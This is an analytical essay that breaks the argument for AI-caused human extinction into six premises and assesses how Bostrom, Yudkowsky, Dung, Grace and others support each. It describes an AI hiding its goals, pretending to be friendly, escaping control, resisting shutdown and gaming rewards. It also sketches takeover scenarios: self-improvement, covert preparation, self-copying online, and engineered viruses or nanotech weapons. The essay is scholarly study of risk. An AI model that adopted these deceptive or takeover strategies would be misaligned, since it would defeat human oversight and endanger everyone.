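# From superintelligence to human extinction: the premises the argument needs and how strong each is

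## What must be true for a superintelligence to cause human extinction?

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction has two stages. First, people build an AI system that is far more capable than they are and has goals that conflict with theirs. Second, that system kills everyone or leaves everyone to die. A large literature deals with the first stage. The second stage contains several separate claims, each of which could be false, but many statements of the argument cover it in a sentence or two, as though conflict with a much cleverer opponent could only end in extinction.

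### The system

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, science and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for Edge, defined it as one that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit its development that more than 71,000 people have signed, uses a similar standard. A program that could only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat every grandmaster, but one that could outdo the best virologist, general and fundraiser at their own jobs probably would.

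Official American usage is now much looser, so even a program that sorts an agency's mail may be called "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, federal agencies must use the new term for AI in general, while the statutes keep the old one.

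A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. Examples already exist in toy systems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system trained to win a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, and the system learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to pick up shields as protection against monsters, and kept picking them up in a world without monsters.

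Such errors matter more in a capable system because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, power and its own survival. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs, and it could not prove any more theorems if someone switched it off. The thesis has exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to do nothing, and Bales and colleagues report that some critics accept the thesis for some of these subgoals and reject it for others.

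We assume throughout that a superintelligent, goal-directed, misaligned system exists. Whether anyone will build a superintelligence is a separate dispute. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts scientific barriers and a worldwide ban among the things that might prevent it. Whether a superintelligence would be misaligned is also a separate dispute, and the answer depends largely on how well developers can choose and check the goals of the systems they train.

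### The outcome

Extinction is the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this strict definition, so a catastrophe that kills billions doesn't count if anyone survives. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Gorillas are the standard comparison. They still exist, but as Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* (2014), their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

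Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's prospects. On many definitions, it would include a world in which people live comfortably forever under machines they can never overrule. Authors define it differently. Cappelen and colleagues separate extinction from near-extinction (a population drastically reduced for thousands of years), loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of control (AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives), and they count all but the last as existential. A reader therefore has to check which outcomes an estimate of "existential risk" includes before treating it as an estimate of extinction risk. Some survey questions combine the two.

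Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will. For example, the systems that run a country's grid, banks and military drones might stop following commands, and nobody would be able to do anything about it. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to give complete control of the world. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 was an enormous lead but not a decisive one, since the Soviet Union kept its independence and built its own bomb.

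Extinction is a logically stronger conclusion than disempowerment, because dead people have no power, but people can lose all say over their future and still live. Extinction therefore cannot be more probable than disempowerment, and it takes more to establish. A conqueror that controls the capitals, the power grid and the armies can disempower billions of people without going near them, but to cause extinction it would have to reach every one of them.

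Some well-known versions of the argument stop short of human extinction. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the case from competent agents with bad goals in four steps, ending with AI systems controlling the future and directing it against long-run human welfare. AI Impacts' fuller statement, *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, concludes that the future will probably be "extinction-level bad", which describes how bad the future would be but leaves open whether anybody dies.

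### Six premises

Given the system, six further things have to hold before everyone is dead. Each of them takes the earlier ones as given.

1. *Superiority.* The system's abilities exceed those of humanity as a whole, with its tools, institutions and other AI. Suppose that it can out-think any single person, but its opponents are a hundred thousand engineers working with AI systems nearly as good as itself. It may simply lose. AI Impacts likewise argues that the relevant comparison is with people who have the best available technology.

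2. *Access.* The system can turn those abilities into control of money, machines and people. Imagine a superintelligence on a sealed computer whose only output is a stream of proofs, which another program marks valid or invalid. It could be the best strategist that ever existed and have no effect on anything outside mathematics.

3. *Failed opposition.* Neither people nor other AI systems stop it in time. If its operators notice odd bank transfers in the second week and cut the power in the third, the quality of the plan no longer matters.

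4. *Lethality.* Some means within its reach would kill every human being. A disease that killed ninety-nine people in every hundred would be the worst disaster in history and would leave some eighty million alive.

5. *Self-sufficiency.* The system could keep itself running without human labour. If people still mine the copper, mend the power lines and replace the burnt-out chips, then killing them shuts the system down too, and any goal that reaches past that date goes unmet. (It might still kill everyone by miscalculation, or for the sake of a goal it could reach before the power failed, so this premise is less strict than the others.)

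6. *Motive.* The system has more reason to kill everyone, or to let everyone die, than to leave people alive. People could wipe out the gorillas if they set out to, and they have not set out to. A system with every power on this list might treat people the same way.

The words "or to let everyone die" are important in the last premise because extinction doesn't require an intent to kill. Logging and poaching have greatly reduced the number of gorillas without anyone wanting them gone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all people by whether they involve an intent to kill. That intent may belong to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The remaining category covers deaths that nobody intended.

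The earlier *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains how a superintelligence could cause extinction unintentionally. People can survive only in a narrow range of physical, chemical and biological conditions, and most of the states the Earth could be in would kill them. A system powerful enough to remake the planet, with no concern for keeping it within that range, would probably push it out. This is a good argument if the system is both unstoppable and wholly indifferent, but a weaker one if the system has even a slight reason to keep people alive, since it could then see the danger as well as anyone and plan to avoid it.

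### From powerful AI to powerless people

Even human disempowerment does not follow directly from AI systems becoming powerful. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2024), Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power and get it, then asks what else would have to be true for humans to be disempowered.

Bales argues that the claim that AI systems can gain power only if people lose it confuses two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while power-over is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power-over always leaves somebody worse off, but power-to need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain as well. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect AI systems to acquire power-to, but a further argument is needed to show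 that people would lose as a result.

Bales distinguishes several ways people could lose. "Domination" is illegitimate AI power over people, "incapacitation" is the loss of the capacity to find food and shelter, form ties and build a decent life, and "disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. One can happen without another. For example, if AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way and left people most of the Earth's resources, people might live very well but have almost no say in what happened from then on. Disempowerment, as defined above, is permanent disenfranchisement.

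Bales suggests that AI systems might seek power over people either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. Force must also work better than trade, which is far from obvious when people can strike back with their own AI systems or ally with rival ones.

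AI systems might instead cause extinction by taking resources that people need. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but the systems' goals must be broad in scope. For example, a trading system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, has a use for almost any resource, unlike one built to advise on a single trade within the next minute.

The case then rests on ten claims, most of them empirical. Four are about goals: some AI systems have them, some of those goals are broad, people cannot control them well enough to make them safe, and seeking power helps achieve them. Three are about success: such systems are substantially more capable than people at the relevant tasks, outnumber them, and are given much of their power. The other three are about circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems gather power in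 settings where doing so leaves others worse off. Bales does not think that all ten must hold, or that all ten together would make disempowerment certain. He considers the case for disempowerment relatively strong if the claims hold in the extreme form that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky envisage. But he judges the existing arguments for them speculative and leaves the matter unsettled.

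An argument for extinction needs more than these ten claims. Bales sets extinction aside, so none of them is about whether a superintelligence could kill everyone or run without people. He says only that disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction, since many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues. One of his reasons to expect domination, that a system might subdue people for their labour, is also a reason to doubt extinction, because the system would have to keep the labourers alive. His other reasons, preventing interference and gaining resources, don't require keeping people alive, so a case for the motive premise has to rest mainly on those.

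### Sudden and gradual routes

The premises require different things depending on how fast events move. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, in which a superintelligent system directly causes a catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions compound over time. Bostrom's takeover scenario is the best-known example of the decisive route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, argues that no conquest is necessary, because people could gradually lose control of the economy, the state and culture as these come to rely less on human participation and drift away from human interests.

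A sudden extinction requires all six premises to become true at nearly the same time. The system must be stronger than humanity when it acts, opposition must fail within days or weeks, and the means of killing must already be in place. The system must also already have machines to replace human workers, or at least enough robots and spare parts to last until it can build more. This last requirement is hard to meet if the system acts early, because people would still be running the mines and factories it depends on.

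On the gradual route, AI systems initially need only be better and cheaper than people at most work, which requires far less capability than defeating humanity in a fight. They gain access as firms and governments hand over one task after another. Opposition fails because each firm and government has its own reasons to continue, and the systems become more self-sufficient as a by-product of automation.

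The later premises, lethality and motive, are harder to support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path on which AI displaces human labour until people cannot afford what they need to survive. This would ruin anyone who lives on a wage, but families who grow their own food would not starve just because wages collapsed. For them to die, the automated economy would also have to take their land or water, or pollute the air. Without such a step, the gradual route would lead to disempowerment rather than extinction.

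The two routes can also combine. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, slow erosion leads up to a triggering event, after which collapse is irreversible. As a path to extinction, a slow handover followed by a quick killing is easier to believe than either route alone, because by then the AI systems would already hold the money and run the factories. They would still need a weapon that reaches everyone and a reason to use it on people who could no longer do much harm.

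## Who has argued for this step, and how fully?

Most authors who predict extinction argue at length that a superintelligence would be stronger than humanity and would want the resources people live on. They write much less about how it would kill everyone, or how it would keep its own machines running afterwards.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, who believes in the danger and thinks extinction is the most likely way for AI to disempower humanity, also wrote in 2024 that warnings of extreme risk had typically come without systematic arguments. Most of the discussion was in blog posts, internet forums and think-tank reports. Critics therefore had no agreed version of the argument to attack, and academics gain little by writing careful rebuttals of forum posts.

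### Three stories of takeover

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, told an early version of the story. It relies on an "intelligence explosion", an idea that *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) traces to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence.

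Such a machine would still need a way to act in the physical world, and Yudkowsky sketched one. In his scenario, the system works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone to get the resulting vials mixed. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones, leading eventually to molecular nanotechnology, machinery that can rearrange matter at the scale of molecules. From then on, events move at the AI's pace, and it doesn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

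In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI kills people out of indifference. It rearranges matter to suit its goal, and people die unless it takes some care to preserve them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The other premises depend heavily on the nanotechnology, which gives the AI access to the physical world, works too fast for anyone to stop, can take people apart along with everything else, and replaces human labour. If the nanotechnology is impossible, or takes twenty years of laboratory work to develop, the premises of access, failed opposition, lethality and self-sufficiency all need a new defence.

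Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more detailed account of the abilities a system would need. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his sixth chapter, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" he thinks would matter most in a takeover:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and talking its way out of human control.
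- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: inventing weapons, surveillance tools and spacecraft.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that could out-hack any one security firm, but not all of them working together, wouldn't have the hacking superpower. A system could also use one ability to gain another, so one that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills.

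Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases:

1. *Pre-criticality.* Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself. At first it depends on them for most of its progress, but it becomes more and more helpful.
2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. This sets off an intelligence explosion, during which it may develop whichever superpowers it lacked.
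3. *Covert preparation.* The AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. *Overt implementation.* The AI carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The second phase is meant to establish superiority, and the third is meant to establish access and failed opposition. For lethality, Bostrom imagines a weapon made of self-replicating machines. The AI spreads them across the world at concentrations too low to detect, and at a set time they all produce nerve gas or tiny killer robots. This would meet even the strict definition of extinction. But the only reason to think the AI could build such a weapon is that it has the technology research superpower, which is defined only as being better at research than everyone else combined. That doesn't guarantee that a particular invention is possible.

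Bostrom also asks how much ability a system would need to take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, alert to existential risks and free of opponents. He thinks it would need surprisingly little, since even human intelligence would be enough. This gives some support to the self-sufficiency premise, because it suggests that a victorious AI need not be vastly cleverer than people to keep an economy going, though it would need robots that could do people's manual work. It doesn't support failed opposition, because Bostrom assumes there are no opponents.

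*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a fictional story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. Sable still needs human workers at that point, so it does not try to kill everyone. The survivors come to depend on it, robots take over their work, and the last people die when a much more capable Sable uses the planet for its own purposes.

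This is a better defence of self-sufficiency than the 2008 story, because Sable replaces its workers before it lets them die. But it also gives people more time to notice what is happening. The disease leaves billions of survivors, including many doctors, soldiers and engineers who might work out where it came from, so human opposition has to keep failing for years instead of days.

### Does the argument have to name the weapon?

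Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable story as an illustration and decline to predict the actual route. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against a far stronger player. The weaker player can predict that they will lose but not which moves will beat them, since anyone who could predict those moves would play just as well.

The chess comparison is a good reply to a critic who thinks people are safe because nobody can describe the winning plan. Showing that one proposed weapon wouldn't work does little to rule out the ones nobody has thought of. But in chess, both players start with the same pieces, and everyone knows the stronger one is trying to win. The comparison therefore assumes that the system is trying to win and has access to the means it would need. It also assumes that something within the system's reach could kill every human being, since no amount of skill would find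 a way if nothing could.

Checkmate also corresponds most naturally to takeover, so the chess comparison is stronger support for disempowerment than for extinction.

Several philosophers have made similar comparisons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could end with both countries losing control of their AI. They think expecting people to control a superintelligence determined to thwart them is like expecting small children to control an adult. They add that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

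The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That's true, but it doesn't show that the threat is probable, so their case has to rest on the more concrete things they describe, such as a system that copies itself across the internet, persuades people to leave it running, or hacks critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also borrow the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the system could send its source code to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. All of these would help the system gain access and overcome opposition.

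To explain the AI's motive, Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. But the dam drowns only the ants in one valley. To cause extinction, the AI's project would have to affect everywhere that people live, including places with little that the AI wants. Rendall and colleagues say that loss of control could endanger human survival, but they don't regard it as inevitable.

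The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to comparisons of this kind in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have never ruled mice. A participant in the reading group answered a related doubt by pointing out that Stone Age humans spread across the planet while chimpanzees did not.

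### Arguments in numbered steps

Dung's argument doesn't depend on any one story. He sets out four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, somebody will build it.
3. If somebody builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.

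The fifth premise is that if such an AI tries to disempower humanity, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. Dung calls this very close to a tautology because he counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat Dung if Carlsen tried. The conclusion then follows logically from the premises.

But the definition puts superiority, access and the failure of opposition into the first premise, so someone who expects armies, rival AI systems or a well-timed shutdown to save humanity has to reject that premise. To support it, Dung first observes that people dominate other mammals because of their cognitive abilities. AI also has advantages that people lack. Its signals travel far faster than those in neurons, it never gets tired, and its copies can coordinate almost instantly. The computers needed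 to train a powerful system could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it.

Dung also thinks people would give such systems access voluntarily, as they have already done by connecting language models to the internet. Once online, a system could spread copies of itself, and nobody could simply turn it off. He thinks an AI short of superintelligence might be enough to disempower humanity if it beat humans in a few fields that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy and persuasion. He finds it hard to conceive of a scenario in which a superintelligence would be unable to do so.

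One of several objections Dung answers is that a weaker AI might try to take over and fail, which would warn people in time. He replies that a system able to do massive damage might also be able to see that it should wait until it was confident of winning. That would remove the warning only if every dangerous system judged its chances correctly, since one overconfident system would be enough to warn people, although they might not respond well.

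Another objection is that people also have reasons to seek power, yet most of them don't try to take over the world. Human motives are messy (some people don't like being the centre of attention, for example), and an AI with similarly messy motives might be reluctant to seize power. Dung replies that such motives would be hard to predict, and that only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing. He also thinks that current training methods might produce systems that pursue their goals more strictly than people do. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that misaligned systems would seek power. It is weaker support for the claim that they would kill everyone, because an AI could leave people alone without caring about their wellbeing.

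Dung's direct argument for extinction takes up only a few sentences near the end of his paper. He argues that the AI could use resources people need to survive, such as space, and that killing everyone seems like "an effective and simple way" to prevent interference. He also finds it hard to think of a plausible reason why a sufficiently advanced AI would keep disempowered people alive, and adds in brackets that he means an AI that does not rely on human labour. He gives real arguments for motive but assumes lethality and self-sufficiency. His own conclusion, disempowerment, requires neither, but anybody who uses his paper to argue for extinction has to defend both.

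Yudkowsky gave his own numbered version of the argument in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), and asked which of the statements Caplan would deny. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The second is instrumental convergence. A system built to make paperclips could harm people without hating them, because it could use their atoms to make more paperclips. Such systems might also hide their real goals until they were nearly certain to win. The third is that AI systems could gain capability very quickly, become far more capable than people, or both.

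Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to tell whether he agreed. Yudkowsky's list supports the premise about motive and gives a reason opposition would fail, namely that people would find out too late. He concluded from the list that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve. That conclusion requires only a serious possibility of disaster, which is much easier to establish than the claim that everyone will die.

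Bales and colleagues, in their review for philosophers, ask four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would lead to catastrophe, and why people would build such systems. They answer the third in one short paragraph, citing the familiar motives of gaining resources and preventing interference. A short answer is enough for their purposes because they count threats to human autonomy or potential as catastrophic even if everyone survives. They also advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to show that the claims are plausible, not to prove them.

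### Which premises each author defends

In the table below, "argued" means the author gives general reasons for the premise. "Illustrated" means the author describes one way it could come true, and "assumed" means the author takes it for granted or derives it from another assumption.

| | Superiority | Access | Failed opposition | Lethality | Self-sufficiency | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
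| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Argued, from self-improvement | Illustrated, with mail-order proteins | Argued, from the AI's speed | Assumed, given nanotechnology | Assumed, given nanotechnology | Argued, from the use of people's atoms |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Argued, from self-improvement | Argued, from the superpowers | Argued, from secrecy | Illustrated, with a self-replicating weapon | Assumed, given advanced technology | Argued, from resources and interference |
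| Dung, 2024 | Argued, from speed and copying | Argued briefly | Argued briefly | Assumed | Assumed | Argued, from resources and interference |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Argued | Illustrated, with Sable | Argued, from the chess comparison | Illustrated, with a virus and later technology | Illustrated, with robots | Argued, from indifference |

None of the four gives general reasons for lethality or self-sufficiency. Lethality requires only that some means of killing everyone is within the system's reach, so one working example would be enough. Bostrom's example is self-replicating machines that release nerve gas across the whole planet. No such machines exist, so the example shows only that the premise would hold if somebody could build them.

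An illustration of self-sufficiency also leaves out how long an AI would take to achieve it. An AI that needed thirty years to replace its human workers would have to avoid defeat for all that time.

### Gaps that someone might fill

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the argument in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the future will therefore very likely be bad. Most of our six premises would fall under the third step. The reason she gives for that step is that superhuman systems would either destroy humanity quickly or gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources. People could survive a gradual loss of control.

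Grace calls her objections "gaps" and allows that they might be filled, or that someone may already have filled them in writing she hasn't read. In some cases she thinks she could probably find an answer herself, but she doesn't know what it would be. Some of the gaps are about capability, which bear on superiority, and several are about goals, which bear on motive.

The most important of these is about what it means for a system to have a goal. In one strict sense, it means maximising utility, or always doing whatever best serves a fixed measure of how good an outcome is. For many such measures, a maximiser has a reason to control anything that could help, which might include every resource in the universe. But Grace points out that a system can reliably push towards a result without taking every opportunity to achieve it. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by making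 plans and forecasting the market, but never consider building nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they were not designed to behave that way.

Defenders can reply that such systems would become stricter over time, since an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to fix them. Grace accepts some pressure in this direction but doubts that it always works. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, which leaves its preferences just as inconsistent as before. She suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, so the example weakens the reply but doesn't refute it.

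The motive premise requires goals that are long-lasting as well as broad. For example, a player who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time acquiring resources to get better at chess.

Yudkowsky has warned against reasoning directly from what an AI could do to what it would do. This mistake is known as the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" and comes up in discussion of his related chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. A superintelligence could make gigantic cheesecakes, but the future won't be full of them unless it also wants to make them. Likewise, being able to kill everyone doesn't mean it would want to. Yudkowsky answers that people's atoms and resources, unlike giant cheesecakes, would be useful for almost any ambitious goal. That is a good reason to expect conflict over resources, but it doesn't settle whether killing the last few million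 people would be worth the effort.

Dung mentions another critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, who faulted an earlier argument by Joseph Carlsmith for leaving some steps unstated. Dung wrote out his own premises partly to avoid that criticism, and he invited sceptics to say which premises they reject.

### How people argue about it in conversation

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests said about AI risk across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to turn each guest's opinions into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion, the premises behind it and the links between them. Two models worked separately, and a third combined their results. The models also added unstated premises that were needed for the conclusion to follow. Two people checked 200 of the chains, and both accepted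 196 without reservations.

Of the 1,943 conclusions in the collection, 209 were about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Across all topics, 76 percent of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Skipping steps is therefore common in conversation. Pessimists don't seem especially prone to giving short arguments, since pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues counted premises but did not judge whether any of the arguments were sound.

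The most common pessimistic mechanism for existential risk, which appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. The next most common, in 11 chains, was that technology outpaces human oversight. The 12 speakers may have given further steps, but the summary of their shared mechanism is mostly about motive. Such goals give a system no reason to protect people. To argue for extinction, a speaker would also have to explain how the system gets the power to kill people and how it manages without them.

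Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning diverged. Their conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk. Claims about cause and effect made up 40 percent of the underlying disagreements, forecasts 26 percent, and values only 11 percent. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a failure. LeCun pointed out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy replied that extinction allows no second chance. They disagreed about whether opposition would fail, but did not dispute how a superintelligence would kill everyone.

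## Does being smarter than any person make a system stronger than all of humanity?

Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, not the other way around. It is natural to attribute this power to humans' greater intelligence, and to expect that a machine much smarter than people would have the same power over them. Yudkowsky drew this comparison in 2017 in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that cites the exchange, calls the comparison "pretty compelling" before questioning it.

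The comparison is between two species, but the superiority premise is about one system against all of humanity. A system could be smarter than any one person and still be weaker than everyone combined, just as a heavyweight champion can beat any one person in a stadium but would lose to the whole crowd.

Most of Grace's objections to this premise concern a system only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Some are weaker when applied to a superintelligence, but others apply no matter how clever the system is.

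### Where human power comes from

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in America today, to show how little one person's intelligence achieves alone. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks from across the ocean. He can do this thanks to discoveries that people shared and saved over thousands of years, and to banks, messaging systems and other ways of working with strangers. Grace thinks that without such an inheritance, human-level intelligence gets you almost nothing, just "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

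In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) goes further and argues that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people can't open up between people and machines. He attributes that gap to two steps, symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Both took humans from nothing to something, which he thinks can happen only once. For example, people once had no idea how species arose, and now they understand evolution by natural selection. A superintelligence could refine that theory but couldn't repeat the leap. Vinding adds that both steps came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, and that early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn as people today but lacked a culture that could teach them.

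A large brain is not enough on its own. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding points out that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as people. Humans also have nimble hands, an upright walk and vocal cords, and he thinks humans would have been almost helpless if they had lacked any one of these.

Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, so they could understand a lot about a mind more capable than their own. This is a good argument that a superintelligence need not be incomprehensible to us, but we could understand it and still lose to it, just as a chess player can understand the game perfectly well and lose every time. One side can also win without having an ability that the other lacks entirely. When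 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, both sides had language and technology built up over many generations. The Spanish had better weapons, and disease and local allies helped them.

The point about culture also matters less if AI systems can inherit the same culture. Much of it is on the internet, but people also learn by copying each other's habits, and a factory contains its designers' ideas, which may never have been written down. Grace guesses that AI systems will still absorb humanity's knowledge more easily than people do, and coordinate better too. If so, they may be in an even stronger position than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. Her objection then changes the reason for expecting AI to be powerful but casts little doubt on the conclusion, unless people deny AI systems the rights and positions that let a person use what society knows.

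### One genius and a hundred thousand engineers

Grace's point about scale is harder to answer. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent even better weapons by itself are confusing what a human can do with what a human society can do, and are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. In her view, a system twice as smart as anyone else could get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but it wouldn't have technology twice as good. She also expects companies to sell most of what such a system invents, so the rest of society would benefit too.

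The strength of this objection depends on the task. Enriching uranium takes many people doing different jobs, and one genius can't replace them. But Grace describes a task at which only the best mind counts. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, and nobody can solve a ten. Then society can't solve a ten either, so the first AI to solve one is better at this task than all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Finding a hidden flaw in software may be a task of this kind. A superintelligence would probably overtake humanity at such tasks long before it could match the output of a large industrial project.

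Vinding argues that people use "intelligence" to mean both cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals, and so assume that an increase in one brings an equal increase in the other. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People could then improve their machines more quickly, but most machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency couldn't double more than a couple of times. Vinding doesn't think the usual reasoning supports odds above, say, one in a thousand that an AI will improve itself until it can overpower civilisation. The limits he describes are real, but they apply to growth, and a system that took over the existing power stations wouldn't need better ones.

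A defender of the superiority premise can accept all this and reply that developers won't stop at a machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann. People want AI to do things that nobody can do yet, such as prevent every disease. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, a party that wins an election by using AI to place its advertisements will need a better AI next time, when its opponents have one too. If developers keep meeting such demands, they will eventually build a system strong enough to overpower humanity as it is today.

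But humanity would have changed by then as well. A modern soldier is far better armed than any of those 168 Spaniards but still can't conquer a country alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too.

### People with AI tools

For the same reason, Grace argues that an AI agent's real rival is a person with the latest AI tools. An agent making pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist using an image generator in 2022.

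The agent might still have some advantages. Developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool. An agent can also keep the final goal in view at every step, and it avoids passing work back and forth. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mainly in small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may spend less on groceries but won't be much better at choosing a mortgage, because anybody can take a minute to use a calculator for that. If so, agents would do best in fast-moving situations, while people with tools could still do most advanced science.

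AI research offers some evidence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic found that its agents do more good work when the person directing them understands the subject better. So people were still contributing something that the agents lacked, although the share of work that people led was falling quickly.

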